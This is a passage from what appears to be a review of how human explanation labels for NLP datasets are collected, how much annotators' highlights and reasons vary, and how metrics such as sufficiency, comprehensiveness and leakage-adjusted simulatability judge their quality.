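For the second experiment, Chiang and Lee picked reliable workers by hand after a trial of ten similar tasks. They then tested seven versions of the instructions. Four were vague requests for "words" or "parts" of the text that either supported the answer or were critical for predicting it. Two added four worked examples to one of the vague versions, highlighting either a few key words or longer phrases. The last told workers to consider, for each word, whether removing it would lower their confidence in the answer.

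Chiang and Lee also compared the workers' highlights with those of five automatic explanation methods, two of which are in the table. Gradient measures how strongly a model's output responds to small changes in the numbers that represent a word. Integrated Gradient adds up these responses along a path from a blank input to the real one. The scores are kappas, which measure agreement corrected for chance.

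| Instruction | Words marked in film reviews | Words marked in CoS-E questions | Gradient's agreement with workers, film reviews | Integrated Gradient's agreement with workers, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that support the answer | 36% | 32% | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Words critical for predicting it | 29% | 43% | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Parts that support the answer | 32% | 30% | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Parts critical for predicting it | 38% | 36% | 0.42 | 0.35 |
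| Words whose removal would lower confidence | 21% | 20% | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Supporting parts, with short examples | 36% | 33% | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Supporting parts, with long examples | 45% | 38% | 0.41 | 0.34 |

Workers who saw long examples marked more than twice as much of each film review as those who applied the removal test. The vague wordings had no consistent effect. Asking for "critical" rather than "supporting" words shortened the highlights for film reviews but lengthened them for CoS-E. Workers also seem to have treated "words" and "parts" as the same thing.

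On the film reviews, workers agreed most when they applied the removal test. Agreement was much lower under the other instructions, and worked examples did not raise it, even though they changed how much people marked. Workers apparently learned from the examples how long a highlight should be, but not which words belonged in it. Most of these patterns did not recur on CoS-E, where agreement was generally higher. Chiang and Lee suggest that the shorter texts gave workers fewer words to choose from, and that people share common sense more than they share opinions about films.

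The removal test improves agreement, but it isn't the right instruction for every purpose because it finds only words that matter individually. If a review contains both "best" and "masterpiece", removing either word leaves a reader almost as confident as before, so a strict worker might mark neither. A comprehensive highlight would include both.

The choice of instruction can also change which explanation method appears best. When workers applied the removal test, Integrated Gradient had the highest score of the five methods, at 0.47 against 0.42 for Gradient. With the long examples, its score fell to 0.34, while Gradient scored 0.41. Occlusion, which removes each word and measures the change in the model's output, ranged from 0.26 to 0.34, reaching 0.34 under both the removal test and one of the vague instructions. Smooth Gradient, which averages Gradient over slightly altered copies of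 the input, scored about the same under every instruction.

The differences are modest and come from 100 reviews, and each score uses whichever of the three workers agreed best with the method. On CoS-E, Gradient beat Integrated Gradient under every instruction, but the model got only 48.5% of the answers right, which may have made its highlights less meaningful. The reversal on film reviews still matters for anyone who ranks methods by plausibility, because the workers' instructions changed while the model and texts stayed the same.

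Researchers often cannot check for such effects in existing data. Chiang and Lee reviewed the seven datasets in ERASER, a widely used benchmark for highlights, and found that none included both the workers' qualifications and detailed instructions. Three described only the workers, and four described only the instructions.

### Justifying someone else's label

The workers who wrote the explanations in e-SNLI, CoS-E and ECQA were explaining answers that the researchers gave them. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) calls an explanation ecologically valid only if the person who wrote it also chose the label. Otherwise, the worker may not believe the label is right. Wiegreffe and Marasović warn that an annotator who is uncertain about a label can offer only a hypothesis or, at worst, a guess.

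Annotators often disagree with a gold label. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, had at least ten people label each of 122 sentence pairs from MNLI, another NLI dataset, and explain their labels. Twelve of the pairs had received the same label from all five earlier annotators, but the new annotators varied even on these and gave legitimate reasons for the labels that differed.

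For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), Riedler, Orth and colleagues collected five new labels for each of 225 SNLI pairs with the gold label neutral. For 31 of the pairs, a majority of the new labels were entailment. The researchers had selected pairs whose label might change when a photograph replaced the premise, so this rate of about 14% may not apply to SNLI as a whole. Still, an e-SNLI worker who saw one of those 31 pairs had to justify the neutral label, which most of the later annotators rejected, and the two-step procedure offered no way to object.

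This matters less if researchers treat the explanations as arguments for the gold label rather than records of how people reached it. Either way, the procedure discards useful information about an example when a worker can see that its label is doubtful.

Asking the same person for a label and a reason can also change the label. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues had workers rate how relevant web pages were to a search and give a rationale for each rating. Across more than 10,000 judgements, they found that requiring a rationale made the ratings more reliable.

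Explanations may become less uniform, however, when workers also choose the label. In a timing study for *ER-Test* (2022), workers who supplied only highlights had an overlap of 0.78, compared with 0.66 for those who also chose the label. A likely reason is that people who choose different labels mark different words. If so, overlap was higher in the first group partly because the researchers had settled the label in advance. Collecting labels and explanations together added little expense: the researchers paid 25 cents for a label, 30 cents for an explanation and 35 cents for both.

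### What can researchers do about it?

Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend running pilot studies before a large collection to find out how people naturally explain the task. If their explanations tend to share a structure, researchers can build it into the form that annotators fill in. For *COPA-SSE*, for example, workers chose a relation from a list and wrote the two concepts it connected in their own words. The researchers gathered 9,747 of these explanations for 1,500 questions. Such a form prevents some of the worst free-text answers, because "rivers flow trough valleys" would at least have to become a claim about two named things, although a worker could still name irrelevant ones.

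Researchers can also choose and train annotators more carefully. They commonly filter workers by approval rate, but Chiang and Lee found that this alone is a weak filter. *e-SNLI-VE* (2020), which extends e-SNLI to photographs, required a rate above 90% and showed workers three annotated examples. For VCR, a dataset of questions about film scenes, workers had to pass an exam that included writing a question, an answer and a reason, which the researchers checked. The lead researcher then reviewed work and sent out general feedback every 48 hours, and a small group of the best workers rated about one submission in fifty so that the team could remove people with low scores. Almost every reason in VCR is unique, and later researchers found the reasons highly plausible. Because the team used all these measures at once, we can't tell which of them improved the reasons.

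Some researchers give up on crowdsourcing. For *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024), they planned to recruit annotators online, but people struggled to open the annotation tool correctly and to understand every part of the task. After several attempts, the researchers personally instructed two students and a member of their own team, who annotated 104 examples over several weeks. The researchers repeated three examples at the end to check each annotator's consistency over time. Such careful instruction is practical for a test set but would be hard to extend to the half a million pairs in e-SNLI.

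The most recent of these protocols, from November 2026, also uses a small, instructed group. Riedler and colleagues gave 22 annotators a spoken briefing and offered beginners a practice version of the interface. Most were master's students in computer science, and the rest were researchers, including three of the study's authors. The instructions stayed available throughout. For each item, annotators chose a label, explained it in one short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The researchers removed one annotator for poor performance. The confidence ratings let them distinguish hesitant explanations from firm ones, which the e-SNLI procedure did not allow. Confidence stayed fairly high even where annotators disagreed, averaging 4.67 on the text pairs that split three to two.

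If the same annotators cannot both choose and explain the labels, Wiegreffe and Marasović suggest asking each annotator whether they agree with the assigned label. Researchers could then set aside explanations from people who answer no. Checker questions with a known answer are less useful for catching careless workers when the answer is disputable. Jiang and colleagues tried the usual technique of filtering responses with control items from an existing dataset, but found that it did not work for NLI, so they relied on recruiting good annotators. The explanations also helped them identify six responses in which people had misread the sentences, which would have looked like ordinary disagreement from the labels alone.

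Other people can also review the explanations after collection. Wiegreffe and Marasović describe two ways to do this: collect-and-judge, in which reviewers score explanations so that researchers can drop the bad ones, and collect-and-edit, in which reviewers rewrite them. They recommend editing because it can correct one annotator's habits and bring in more varied language, but most of their evidence comes from other kinds of data. In one study, people who edited NLI hypotheses instead of writing them from scratch left fewer unintended clues to the label in part of the data.

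Wiegreffe and Marasović argue for editing explanations partly because of the problems in e-SNLI-VE. In 2019 Xie and colleagues replaced SNLI's premises with the photographs those premises had described, and e-SNLI-VE then combined this dataset with the explanations from e-SNLI. The people who wrote the hypotheses and explanations had never seen the photographs, so much of what they wrote no longer fitted. The e-SNLI-VE team collected new labels and explanations for the neutral pairs in the validation and test sets, but left the training set uncorrected. Wiegreffe and Marasović expect that a full round of editing would have greatly reduced the problems, which is plausible but untested. An editor can check whether a reason supports a label, but cannot know whether it was the original annotator's reason. Editors may also keep an adequate explanation when they would have written a different one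 themselves, so editing could reduce the variety of reasons while improving the wording.

Finally, researchers can spread the work over more people. Wiegreffe and Marasović cite a finding by Geva and colleagues that models can learn the habits of individual annotators when each one supplies between 100 and 1,000 examples. They give e-SNLI as an example of a small pool of annotators, because the original paper reports that 6,325 workers wrote an average of 860 explanations each. That average cannot be right, since it implies about 5.4 million explanations for some 570,000 sentence pairs. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* gives the average as 86, which implies about 544,000 explanations, close to the size of the dataset.

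The corrected average understates how much the pool relied on a few workers. The thesis also gives a standard deviation of 403, so a minority of workers must have written a very large share of the explanations. Together, the two figures imply that the author of a randomly chosen explanation had written nearly 2,000 on average. Limiting the number of explanations per worker would address this directly. The workers who re-annotated pairs for e-SNLI-VE handled only about 20 each on average.

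Aggarwal and colleagues did the reverse with ECQA. They gave all the questions about a given concept to a single annotator, so that the facts in different explanations would not contradict each other and the work would go faster. This makes the dataset more consistent, but a model trained on it will learn one person's account of each concept. The dataset does not show where another annotator would have relied on different facts that were equally true.

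## Do different people explain the same label in the same way?

Highlights are the easiest explanations to compare, because everyone marks the same text and each word is either marked or not. Researchers often report Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but also copes with more than two annotators and with missing annotations:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

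A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) had three crowdworkers classify each of about 20,000 social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal. When the majority chose hateful or offensive, two or three workers highlighted the words that justified that label. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) gives an alpha of 0.46 for agreement on these highlights. But *HateXplain* reports that figure with the class labels and compares it with earlier hate speech datasets, at least one of which has no highlights. This suggests that the figure measures agreement on the labels. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculated alpha separately for each in *Disagreeing Rationales* and got 0.49 for the highlights and 0.42 for the labels.

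In a similar Portuguese dataset, where two experts judged 7,000 comments about Brazilian politicians, agreement was 0.62 for highlights and 0.75 for labels. Overlap, the number of words both annotators marked divided by the number at least one of them marked, averaged 0.35 for the English posts and 0.67 for the Portuguese comments.

Mihaila also reports an alpha of 0.84 for film-review excerpts from SST-2, and 0.64 for CoLA, a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. These figures are not comparable with the others, because two people checked the words a language model had already marked in 195 excerpts and 51 sentences. If the model has marked "excellent", both checkers will probably leave it marked, whereas people who start from unmarked text have to pick out the words themselves.

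More guidance can also raise agreement. Annotators for *X-MuTeST* (2026), a hate speech dataset in three languages, agreed 61–80% of the time in the first rounds, and more often after further training and re-annotation.

Agreement on highlights is also a poor guide to agreement on reasons, so researchers need to read the written explanations. *LiTEx* (2025) describes an e-SNLI pair in which two annotators both highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One explained that people do not usually wear the two together, and the other that people do not wear tank tops in Alaska. For another pair, annotators highlighted different words but gave essentially the same explanation.

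### Different words, different reasons and mistakes

Camburu and colleagues compared human explanations in e-SNLI with two others for the same sentence pair, and the BLEU score was only 22.51. The low score may reflect different wording rather than different reasons. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the premise contains a phone number that begins with 202, and the hypothesis changes this to 555. Four annotators chose contradiction, all because the numbers differ. One wrote "wrong phone numbers" and another wrote "The phone number starts with (202) not with (555)", which have only the word "phone" in common.

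A high BLEU score doesn't guarantee a correct explanation either. One of Camburu and colleagues' models scored 27.58 against the same references, higher than the human explanations did, but only about 64% of its explanations that the researchers checked by hand were correct.

Two explanations of the same label can differ in their wording, in the reason they give, or because someone made a mistake. An e-SNLI pair in *LiTEx* shows that these can be hard to tell apart. In the premise, a person stands outside with a pile of coconuts on the ground. The hypothesis is that the person is near a pile of coconuts, and the label is entailment. One annotator wrote that being with the coconuts implies being near them, and another made the same point in different words. The third wrote that someone standing near a pile of coconuts would be outside. This annotator argued in the wrong direction, from the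 hypothesis to something the premise already says, but the explanation could be mistaken for a new reason.

The clearest examples of different reasons come from LiveNLI, Jiang and colleagues' dataset of 122 sentence pairs. In one premise, a speaker is sick of winter because everything looks dead. The hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." One annotator chose contradiction because the speaker had complained about winter, not summer. Another chose it because someone who hates winter for its dead plants probably loves summer. Only the first annotator assumed that both sentences were about the same season.

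Jiang and colleagues use the term "within-label variation" for cases where people choose the same label for different reasons. They counted two explanations as different if the explanations focused on different parts of the sentences or made different assumptions. By this standard they found 16 cases, which they put at about 13% of the dataset.

Some annotators took different parts of a sentence to be its main point. One hypothesis was that the commentator George Stephanopoulos has a very large following among pundits because of his stance on air strikes. One annotator chose neutral partly because "most pundits" could mean two out of three, which is not a large following. Another chose neutral because the pundits might follow him for some other reason. Differences over the main point contributed to disagreement about the label in 28 of the 122 pairs.

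### Sorting the reasons

*LiTEx* introduces a taxonomy of NLI explanations with eight categories. Six rely on the text and two on knowledge from outside it.

| Category | What the explanation relies on |
|---|---|
| Coreference | Whether words in the two sentences refer to the same person or thing |
| Syntactic | A change in sentence structure that keeps the meaning |
| Semantic | Related word meanings, such as synonyms or opposites |
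| Pragmatic | What a sentence implies or presupposes beyond its literal meaning |
| Absence of mention | Information in the hypothesis that the premise neither supports nor contradicts |
| Logical structure conflict | A logical clash, such as two properties that exclude each other |
| Factual knowledge | Everyday facts, such as that fire is hot |
| Inferential knowledge | Norms, customs and likely causes, such as the custom in some cultures of not wearing white to a funeral |

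A trained annotator used the taxonomy to categorize the three explanations for each of 1,002 e-SNLI pairs. The explanations fell into more than one category for 61% of the pairs. The rate was 78% for entailment, 57% for contradiction and 48% for neutral. Entailment may vary most because its explanations have to cover everything new in the hypothesis, and annotators who give only one argument may choose different ones.

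When a second person sorted 201 other explanations, the two sorters agreed with a kappa of 0.86. This shows that people can apply the categories consistently, but it doesn't show whether annotators explain labels consistently.

The rate of 61% is much higher than the 13% in LiveNLI, but Jiang and colleagues counted only very different explanations, while *LiTEx* counted any difference in category. *LiTEx* also split some long explanations into parts, so one person who gave two reasons could make a pair count as varied. The coconut pair counts as varied too, although the two annotators who argued from "with" to "near" gave the same reason, because one explanation was classed as semantic and the other as inferential knowledge.

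The taxonomy can also hide variation. For the swing pair, one annotator might write that the premise doesn't mention a family relationship, and another that it doesn't mention playing. These are separate reasons, and either would make the pair neutral, but both would fall under absence of mention.

### Finding the mistakes

These counts don't measure the quality of the explanations. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used a second round of annotation to separate mistakes from legitimate variation. In the first round, four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs and explained each label they chose in one sentence, producing 1,933 explained labels. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations for each pair, including their own, without names, and judged whether each one made sense for its label.

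Annotators stood by 89% of their own explanations. At least two of the other three annotators accepted 83% of the explanations. People will therefore often accept a reason they read, whether or not they would have given it themselves.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the people who chose it still accept their own explanation for it. For a pair about Jesuit missionaries, one annotator chose entailment, writing that both sentences suggested "that the speaker does not understand". Neither sentence mentions such a speaker, and all four annotators rejected the explanation, including the one who wrote it.

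Other cases are less clear. In one, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. An annotator chose contradiction because the text gives a price in cents, then rejected this explanation in the second round. Two of the other three annotators accepted it, but the label still counts as an error. The opposite, where only the other annotators rejected an explanation, happened more often with neutral labels. Of the 153 neutral explanations that failed at least one of the two tests, 92 failed for this reason alone.

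Some annotators may have changed their minds because they had read better explanations. If so, the second round is a good test of whether a reason holds up as an argument, but a poor test of whether it was the annotator's real reason at the time. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the two rounds to study how consistent annotators are with themselves and with each other. It describes the original explanations as reasoning captured during labelling rather than rationalisation afterwards. Collecting labels and explanations together helps, but it can't rule out rationalisation, since the passers-by in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment also gave their reasons just after choosing.

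Removing the labels that annotators no longer supported raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, and keeping only the labels that their peers accepted raised it to 0.69. These figures measure agreement on labels, not on explanations. Some increase is expected, because unusual labels are more likely to be rejected.

### Do people who share a label share a reason?

Hong and colleagues sorted the explanations in LiveNLI and VariErr into the *LiTEx* categories. For each pair of annotators, they then calculated two conditional kappas, where T is the category of reason and L is the label:

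κ(T | L) = agreement on the category, among items where both annotators chose the same label

κ(L | T) = agreement on the label, among items where both annotators gave the same category of reason

Suppose two annotators chose the same label for 60 sentence pairs and gave the same category of reason for 36 of them, or 60%. If they would match on 30% by chance, κ(T | L) is (0.60 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.43.

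In both datasets, κ(L | T) was higher than κ(T | L). People who chose the same label often gave different kinds of reasons, though those who gave the same kind of reason usually agreed on the label. Both kappas were higher in VariErr than in LiveNLI.

Hong and colleagues conclude that reasons are the main source of variation, but part of the asymmetry may come from the categories themselves. Absence of mention, for example, occurs mostly with the neutral label. If every category occurred with only one label, two people whose explanations fell into the same category would always have chosen the same label, and κ(L | T) would be 1 however much their reasons varied.

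When all four annotators chose the same label, 76% of the pairs of explanations in VariErr and 62% of those in LiveNLI fell into the same category. When the annotators' choices covered all three labels, the figures fell to 50% and 54%. In LiveNLI, then, agreement on a label is weak evidence that the annotators had the same kind of reason.

People can also give the same kind of reason for different labels, though this sometimes looks like a mistake. In one example, the hypothesis is that an author's hunches were unrealistic, which is not stated in the premise. One annotator chose neutral for this reason. Another chose contradiction because "It was not stated that the hunches were unrealistic." This reason does not support contradiction, because a claim can be missing from the premise and still be true.

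The reason can change even when the same person gives the same label twice. Riedler and colleagues had annotators judge each hypothesis against a written premise, then against the photograph that the premise described. They compared the explanations for 170 items where the pattern of disagreement had changed between text and photograph. With five annotators per item, this gave 850 pairs of explanations:

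| What happened between text and photograph | Pairs of explanations |
|---|---|
| Label and reason both changed | 414 |
| Label and reason both stayed the same | 234 |
| Label stayed the same, reason changed | 157 |
| Unclear, or label changed and reason stayed the same | 45 |

The reason differed in 157 (40%) of the 391 pairs that had the same label and a clear comparison. A second person checked 101 of the 850 pairs and agreed with the original classification 89% of the time (kappa = 0.74).

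Researchers who compared only the labels would have missed these changes in people's reasons. But the 40% does not measure how often people change their reasons when nothing else changes, because the photographs contained new evidence and the researchers left out the items where the pattern of disagreement had stayed the same.

### Personal habits and group differences

Some differences between annotators recur across examples. Hong and colleagues compared four LiveNLI annotators who had worked on many of the same items. One used inferential knowledge in 54% of explanations, and another in only 16%. In VariErr, one annotator pointed to missing information 44% of the time and another 28%.

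Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, tested whether a program could identify who wrote an explanation in VariErr. They turned each label and explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then removed the part that reflected the sentence pair. The program identified the right one of the four annotators 57% of the time from a single annotation, compared with 25% by guessing. Its accuracy rose to 96% when it was given the average of 50 annotations by the same person.

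This is strong evidence that annotators have stable habits, but not all of these habits involve reasoning. Annotators also differed in how long their explanations were and how often they wrote in the first person or used words such as "may". A program that used only such features of style was right 50% of the time from a single annotation. Some of the rest could come from annotators' preferences for particular labels.

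Explanations may also differ between social groups. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* compared the words that Black, Latino and White annotators highlighted to support their labels, with each group divided into people under 36 and people over 37. Each of the 744 annotators labelled about ten texts. The comparison covered only the 522 texts on which all six groups had chosen the same label, so disagreement about the label could not explain differences in the highlights.

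On the two sentiment datasets, young Black annotators' highlights matched those of other groups least well. Older White annotators' highlights tended to match other groups' better, especially on commonsense questions. The researchers also extracted highlights from 16 language models. On the sentiment datasets, the models' highlights generally matched those of older annotators better than those of younger annotators of the same ethnicity, though young White annotators were an exception on SST-2. A model that predicted a group's labels well did not necessarily match that group's highlights.

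Each text had only one annotator from each group, so the study can't show whether two young Black annotators, for example, would have agreed with each other more than with anyone else. That makes it hard to tell how much of the variation is between groups and how much is between individuals. But if a benchmark's highlights come mostly from one group, a model may get a higher score for matching that group's highlights, even when everyone agrees on the label.

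### What happens when only one reason counts?

Suppose one annotator calls the swing pair neutral because the woman may not be the child's mother, and another because she may not be playing with the child. Both reasons are valid, but under e-SNLI's rules for neutral pairs, the first annotator would mark "mother" and "daughter", and the second would mark "playing".

The table shows how three models would score on overlap, the number of words in both highlights divided by the number in either. "Merged" means the researchers combine the two human highlights into one. "Best match" means they compare the model's highlight with each person's and keep the higher score.

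| Human reference | Model marks "mother" and "daughter" | Model marks "playing" | Model marks all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator only | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Second annotator only | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Merged | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Best match | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

With a single reference, the same valid reason can score full marks or zero, depending on which annotator the researchers recruited. Even a faithful explanation could lose marks. If the word "playing" led the model to choose neutral and the model highlighted it, that explanation would still score zero against the first annotator's highlight.

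Training on one highlight has a similar effect, because the algorithm treats every unmarked word as unimportant. A common penalty for errors is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. Suppose the model estimates a 90% chance that "playing" belongs in the highlight. If the training example comes from the second annotator, who marked the word, the penalty is −ln(0.9), or about 0.11. If it comes from the first, who did not, the penalty is −ln(0.1), or about 2.30, more than 20 times as large, even though the word is a good reason for the label.

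A text generator divides its probability among all possible sentences, so making the first annotator's explanation more likely leaves less probability for the second's, even though a free-text explanation doesn't explicitly mark other reasons as wrong. Camburu and colleagues collected three explanations for each validation and test pair, but only one for each training pair. A model might still learn both kinds of reason if different annotators used them on similar pairs, though that is less likely if a few people write much of a dataset.

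### One explanation, several, or one for each annotator?

Using one agreed explanation takes little effort and gives the model a consistent target. It makes sense when people have the same reason, as with the phone numbers, or when an organisation wants everyone to apply the same rule. But it is hard to decide what to leave out. Muscato and colleagues discuss a post that attacks supporters of immigration. Two annotators called it hateful and one called it offensive. Only the annotator who called it offensive marked "idiot", so a majority vote removes the word from the highlight, although the insult may have been why that person chose a different label.

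Researchers can instead average the highlights, so that "idiot" gets a weight of one third and "immigration", which all three marked, gets a weight of one. Muscato and colleagues trained models to attend to the words people had marked, using majority, merged or averaged highlights. They scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the words people marked and marks fewer others. The figures below are for one of their training methods. The averaged version also learned from averaged labels.

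| Highlights used for training | English hate speech posts | Portuguese comments |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Merged | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Averaged | 0.68 | 0.66 |

Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer representations, which keep more of the variation, generally perform better, but these results give that only limited support. Averaging did slightly better on the English posts, where annotators disagreed more, but clearly worse on the Portuguese comments. Each model was trained with a single random seed, so the small English difference may be due to chance. For the post about immigration, the model trained on averages highlighted "idiot" but gave "offensive" a probability of 0.7, although two of the three annotators had chosen "hateful".

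Sentences cannot be averaged, so researchers need to keep several references for free-text explanations. *LiTEx* scores each generated explanation against whichever human explanation it matches best. This lets a model use either reason for the swing pair, but also lets it match a bad reference. In VariErr, annotators no longer accepted 11% of their own explanations. If a pair had three references and each had an independent 11% chance of being bad, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one was. The rate may be lower for ordinary sentence pairs, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues chose pairs that people were known to disagree about. Still, several references are much safer if someone has checked them first. Best-match scoring also cannot show whether a model knows more than one reason, because a model can get full marks by always giving the same one.

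Keeping each annotator's explanations separate preserves the most information. Researchers can then see whether an unusual reason is a one-off or a habit. Chen and colleagues train models to imitate individual annotators, treating the other annotators' explanations as valid but less typical of the person being imitated. Studying annotators individually takes a lot of data, though, because researchers can learn little about an annotator from one explanation. The best evidence so far comes from datasets with only four annotators each.

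For grading, a checked set of several explanations is the best of these options because it allows different valid reasons without allowing every mistake. For training, the choice depends on whether the model should learn one standard, a range of good reasons or a particular person's way of explaining. Researchers can make that choice after collecting the data, even if they later merge or average the explanations, as long as they record who wrote each one. Hong and colleagues had to leave e-SNLI out of their comparison of individual annotators because the dataset doesn't identify its annotators.

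## How can the quality of an explanation label be measured?

Agreement between annotators shows whether their explanations are alike, but not whether they are good. Researchers can also test whether an explanation helps a person or a model choose the label. For a highlight, they usually hide the rest of the text. For a free-text explanation, they compare the answers people or models give with and without it. In all these tests, the person or model has the explanation while answering, which is different from learning from explanations beforehand.

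### Covering the rest of the text

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, tested human highlights from six datasets in this way. A classifier assigns a probability to each label. The test takes the label it prefers after reading the full text, and checks how that label's probability changes when the classifier reads only the highlight, or only the unmarked remainder:

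sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(highlight only))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full text) − p(remainder only))

Suppose a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 from a full review, 0.90 from the highlighted words alone and 0.35 from the remaining words. Sufficiency is 0.95 because the highlighted words preserve nearly all of the model's confidence, and comprehensiveness is 0.60 because removing them greatly reduces that confidence.

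Many human highlights scored poorly, and a more accurate classifier does not necessarily give them better scores. The most accurate model was RoBERTa, a language model trained on a large amount of text before it was trained on each task. On five of the six datasets, human highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests, which are older and simpler. Comprehensiveness for RoBERTa was only 0.3 to 0.5.

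A low sufficiency score may result from a problem with the annotation or with the model. For the fact-checking claim about *No Way Out*, the annotator did not highlight the album's title in the source text, and the highlight's sufficiency was 0.005. In an e-SNLI pair, a man sits on a couch in the premise and is "laying down" on it in the hypothesis. The annotator marked "sits" and "laying", which is enough for a person to see the contradiction, but sufficiency was only 0.002. Carton and colleagues attribute this score to the model not having learned how the two words are related.

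Human highlights and the formulas also mismatch when the model gets the label wrong, because the highlights support the gold label but the formulas use the label the model chose. A good highlight that makes the model less confident in its mistake therefore gets a lower sufficiency score.

Low comprehensiveness is not always a fault. Wiegreffe and Marasović describe a review that uses the word "great" more than once. Marking one occurrence is a valid justification, but a model can still use the others. Carton and colleagues found a comment with two personal attacks, only one of which the annotator had marked. The highlight had a perfect sufficiency score of 1.0 but a comprehensiveness score of 0.001. Wiegreffe and Marasović conclude that a valid highlight must be sufficient, but that researchers need comprehensiveness only for deletion tests of faithfulness.

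### Why nobody can highlight "no personal attack"

That comment comes from WikiAttack, the personal-attack dataset in which annotators have nothing to highlight in harmless comments. Marking the friendly words instead would not help, because a friendly phrase can appear next to an insult. The comment is labelled harmless because someone read the whole comment and found no attack. Marking every word would technically be sufficient, but the reader would learn nothing from it.

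An empty highlight can receive a high sufficiency score. The comment "makes sense. have a good one" has no highlighted words, but its sufficiency is 0.971. RoBERTa predicts "no attack" even when it receives a blank text, so removing every word from this comment leaves the prediction almost unchanged.

Carton and colleagues correct for this by comparing each highlight with a blank text:

normalised sufficiency = (sufficiency − sufficiency of a blank text) / (1 − sufficiency of a blank text)

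For the friendly comment, the first two terms are both 0.971, so the score falls to 0. After the correction, highlights for harmless comments across WikiAttack were barely more informative than no text. Neutral pairs in e-SNLI have a milder form of the same problem. Their highlights cover about 16% of the words, compared with nearly 40% in entailment pairs.

### Does a less confident model make more mistakes?

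A model can lose confidence and still predict the right label, so Carton and colleagues also measured accuracy. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, human highlights had a sufficiency of 0.85, but RoBERTa answered more questions correctly from the highlights than from the full text. On the film-review excerpts in SST, sufficiency was almost the same, but accuracy was lower with the highlights than with the full text.

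The models had also learned from complete texts, which look very different from a handful of disconnected words. When Carton and colleagues both trained and tested RoBERTa on highlights, accuracy improved on four of the six datasets, and by a large amount on e-SNLI. Some of e-SNLI's low sufficiency therefore came from the unfamiliar format rather than missing evidence.

Gradually removing random words from a highlight gives more detail about its quality. If sufficiency falls slowly, the highlight contains words that are irrelevant or repeat each other's evidence. Comprehensiveness helps distinguish the two cases, because it drops quickly if each removed word could have supported the label by itself and slowly if the removed words were irrelevant. By this test, highlights in the film-review and personal-attack datasets contained redundant evidence. In e-SNLI and MultiRC, the highlighted parts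 depended more on one another, as "sits" and "laying" do.

The most recent check, *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025), also suggests that sufficiency depends on the model as much as on the highlight. It compared four small language models on six datasets. When the unmarked words were removed, BERT generally became less confident, while ModernBERT, a newer relative, generally became more confident. In one film-review excerpt, the highlight "the greatest family-oriented" seemed more positive alone than in context. Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency measures how much the surrounding words affect a particular model. It did not predict whether training with the highlights would improve classification. A researcher who discards every low-scoring highlight may therefore be fitting the dataset to one model.

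### When giving away the answer earns full marks

Covering the input works less well for free text, because an explanation may depend on the question it answers. Researchers usually leave the input visible and measure simulatability:

simulatability = accuracy with input and explanation − accuracy with input alone

Researchers developed this measure to test whether an explanation helps an observer predict a model's answer. When they grade human explanations, the observer usually has to predict the gold label instead.

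Suppose a reader gets 60 of 100 multiple-choice questions right unaided and 85 right with explanations that each supply a relevant fact. Simulatability is then 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25. If each explanation instead just states the answer, as in "The answer is in the air," the reader gets all 100 right and simulatability rises to 0.40, the highest score possible for this reader, even though these explanations don't tell the reader why any answer is correct.

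This is label leakage, and it can be much less obvious, as in the recurring patterns in e-SNLI. "Mother does not imply daughter" is useless as an explanation of the swing pair, but "does not imply" is a strong hint that the label is neutral. A model could learn to use the phrase and ignore the words around it.

An explanation that leaks its label can still be good, because a good argument often makes its conclusion obvious. "A race track is not usually in someone's yard" suggests contradiction even to someone who has not seen the sentence pair. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) therefore does not penalise every explanation that leaks. It aims to distinguish how much explanations help through their content from how much they help by giving away the label.

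They trained a language model called T5 to act as the reader, sometimes hiding the input and sometimes the explanation. If T5 could predict the answer from the explanation alone, they counted the explanation as leaking. They then calculated simulatability separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and took the plain average of the two:

LAS = ½ × (gain among non-leaking explanations + gain among leaking explanations)

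Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. These raise the reader's accuracy from 60% to 95%, a gain of 35 percentage points. The other 20 raise it from 60% to 70%, a gain of 10 points. Ordinary simulatability is the average gain over all 100 explanations, which is 30 points because most of them leak. LAS is 22.5 points because it weights the two groups equally.

By this method, human explanations leaked about 85% of the time in CoS-E and 97% in e-SNLI. Their LAS scores were 14.73 points for CoS-E and 4.31 for e-SNLI. Hase and colleagues warn against comparing datasets because the scores depend on how hard the task is, so CoS-E's higher score does not show that its explanations are better. Giving leaking and non-leaking explanations equal weight also makes the scores hard to compare, because the 3% of e-SNLI explanations that did not leak determined half of that dataset's score.

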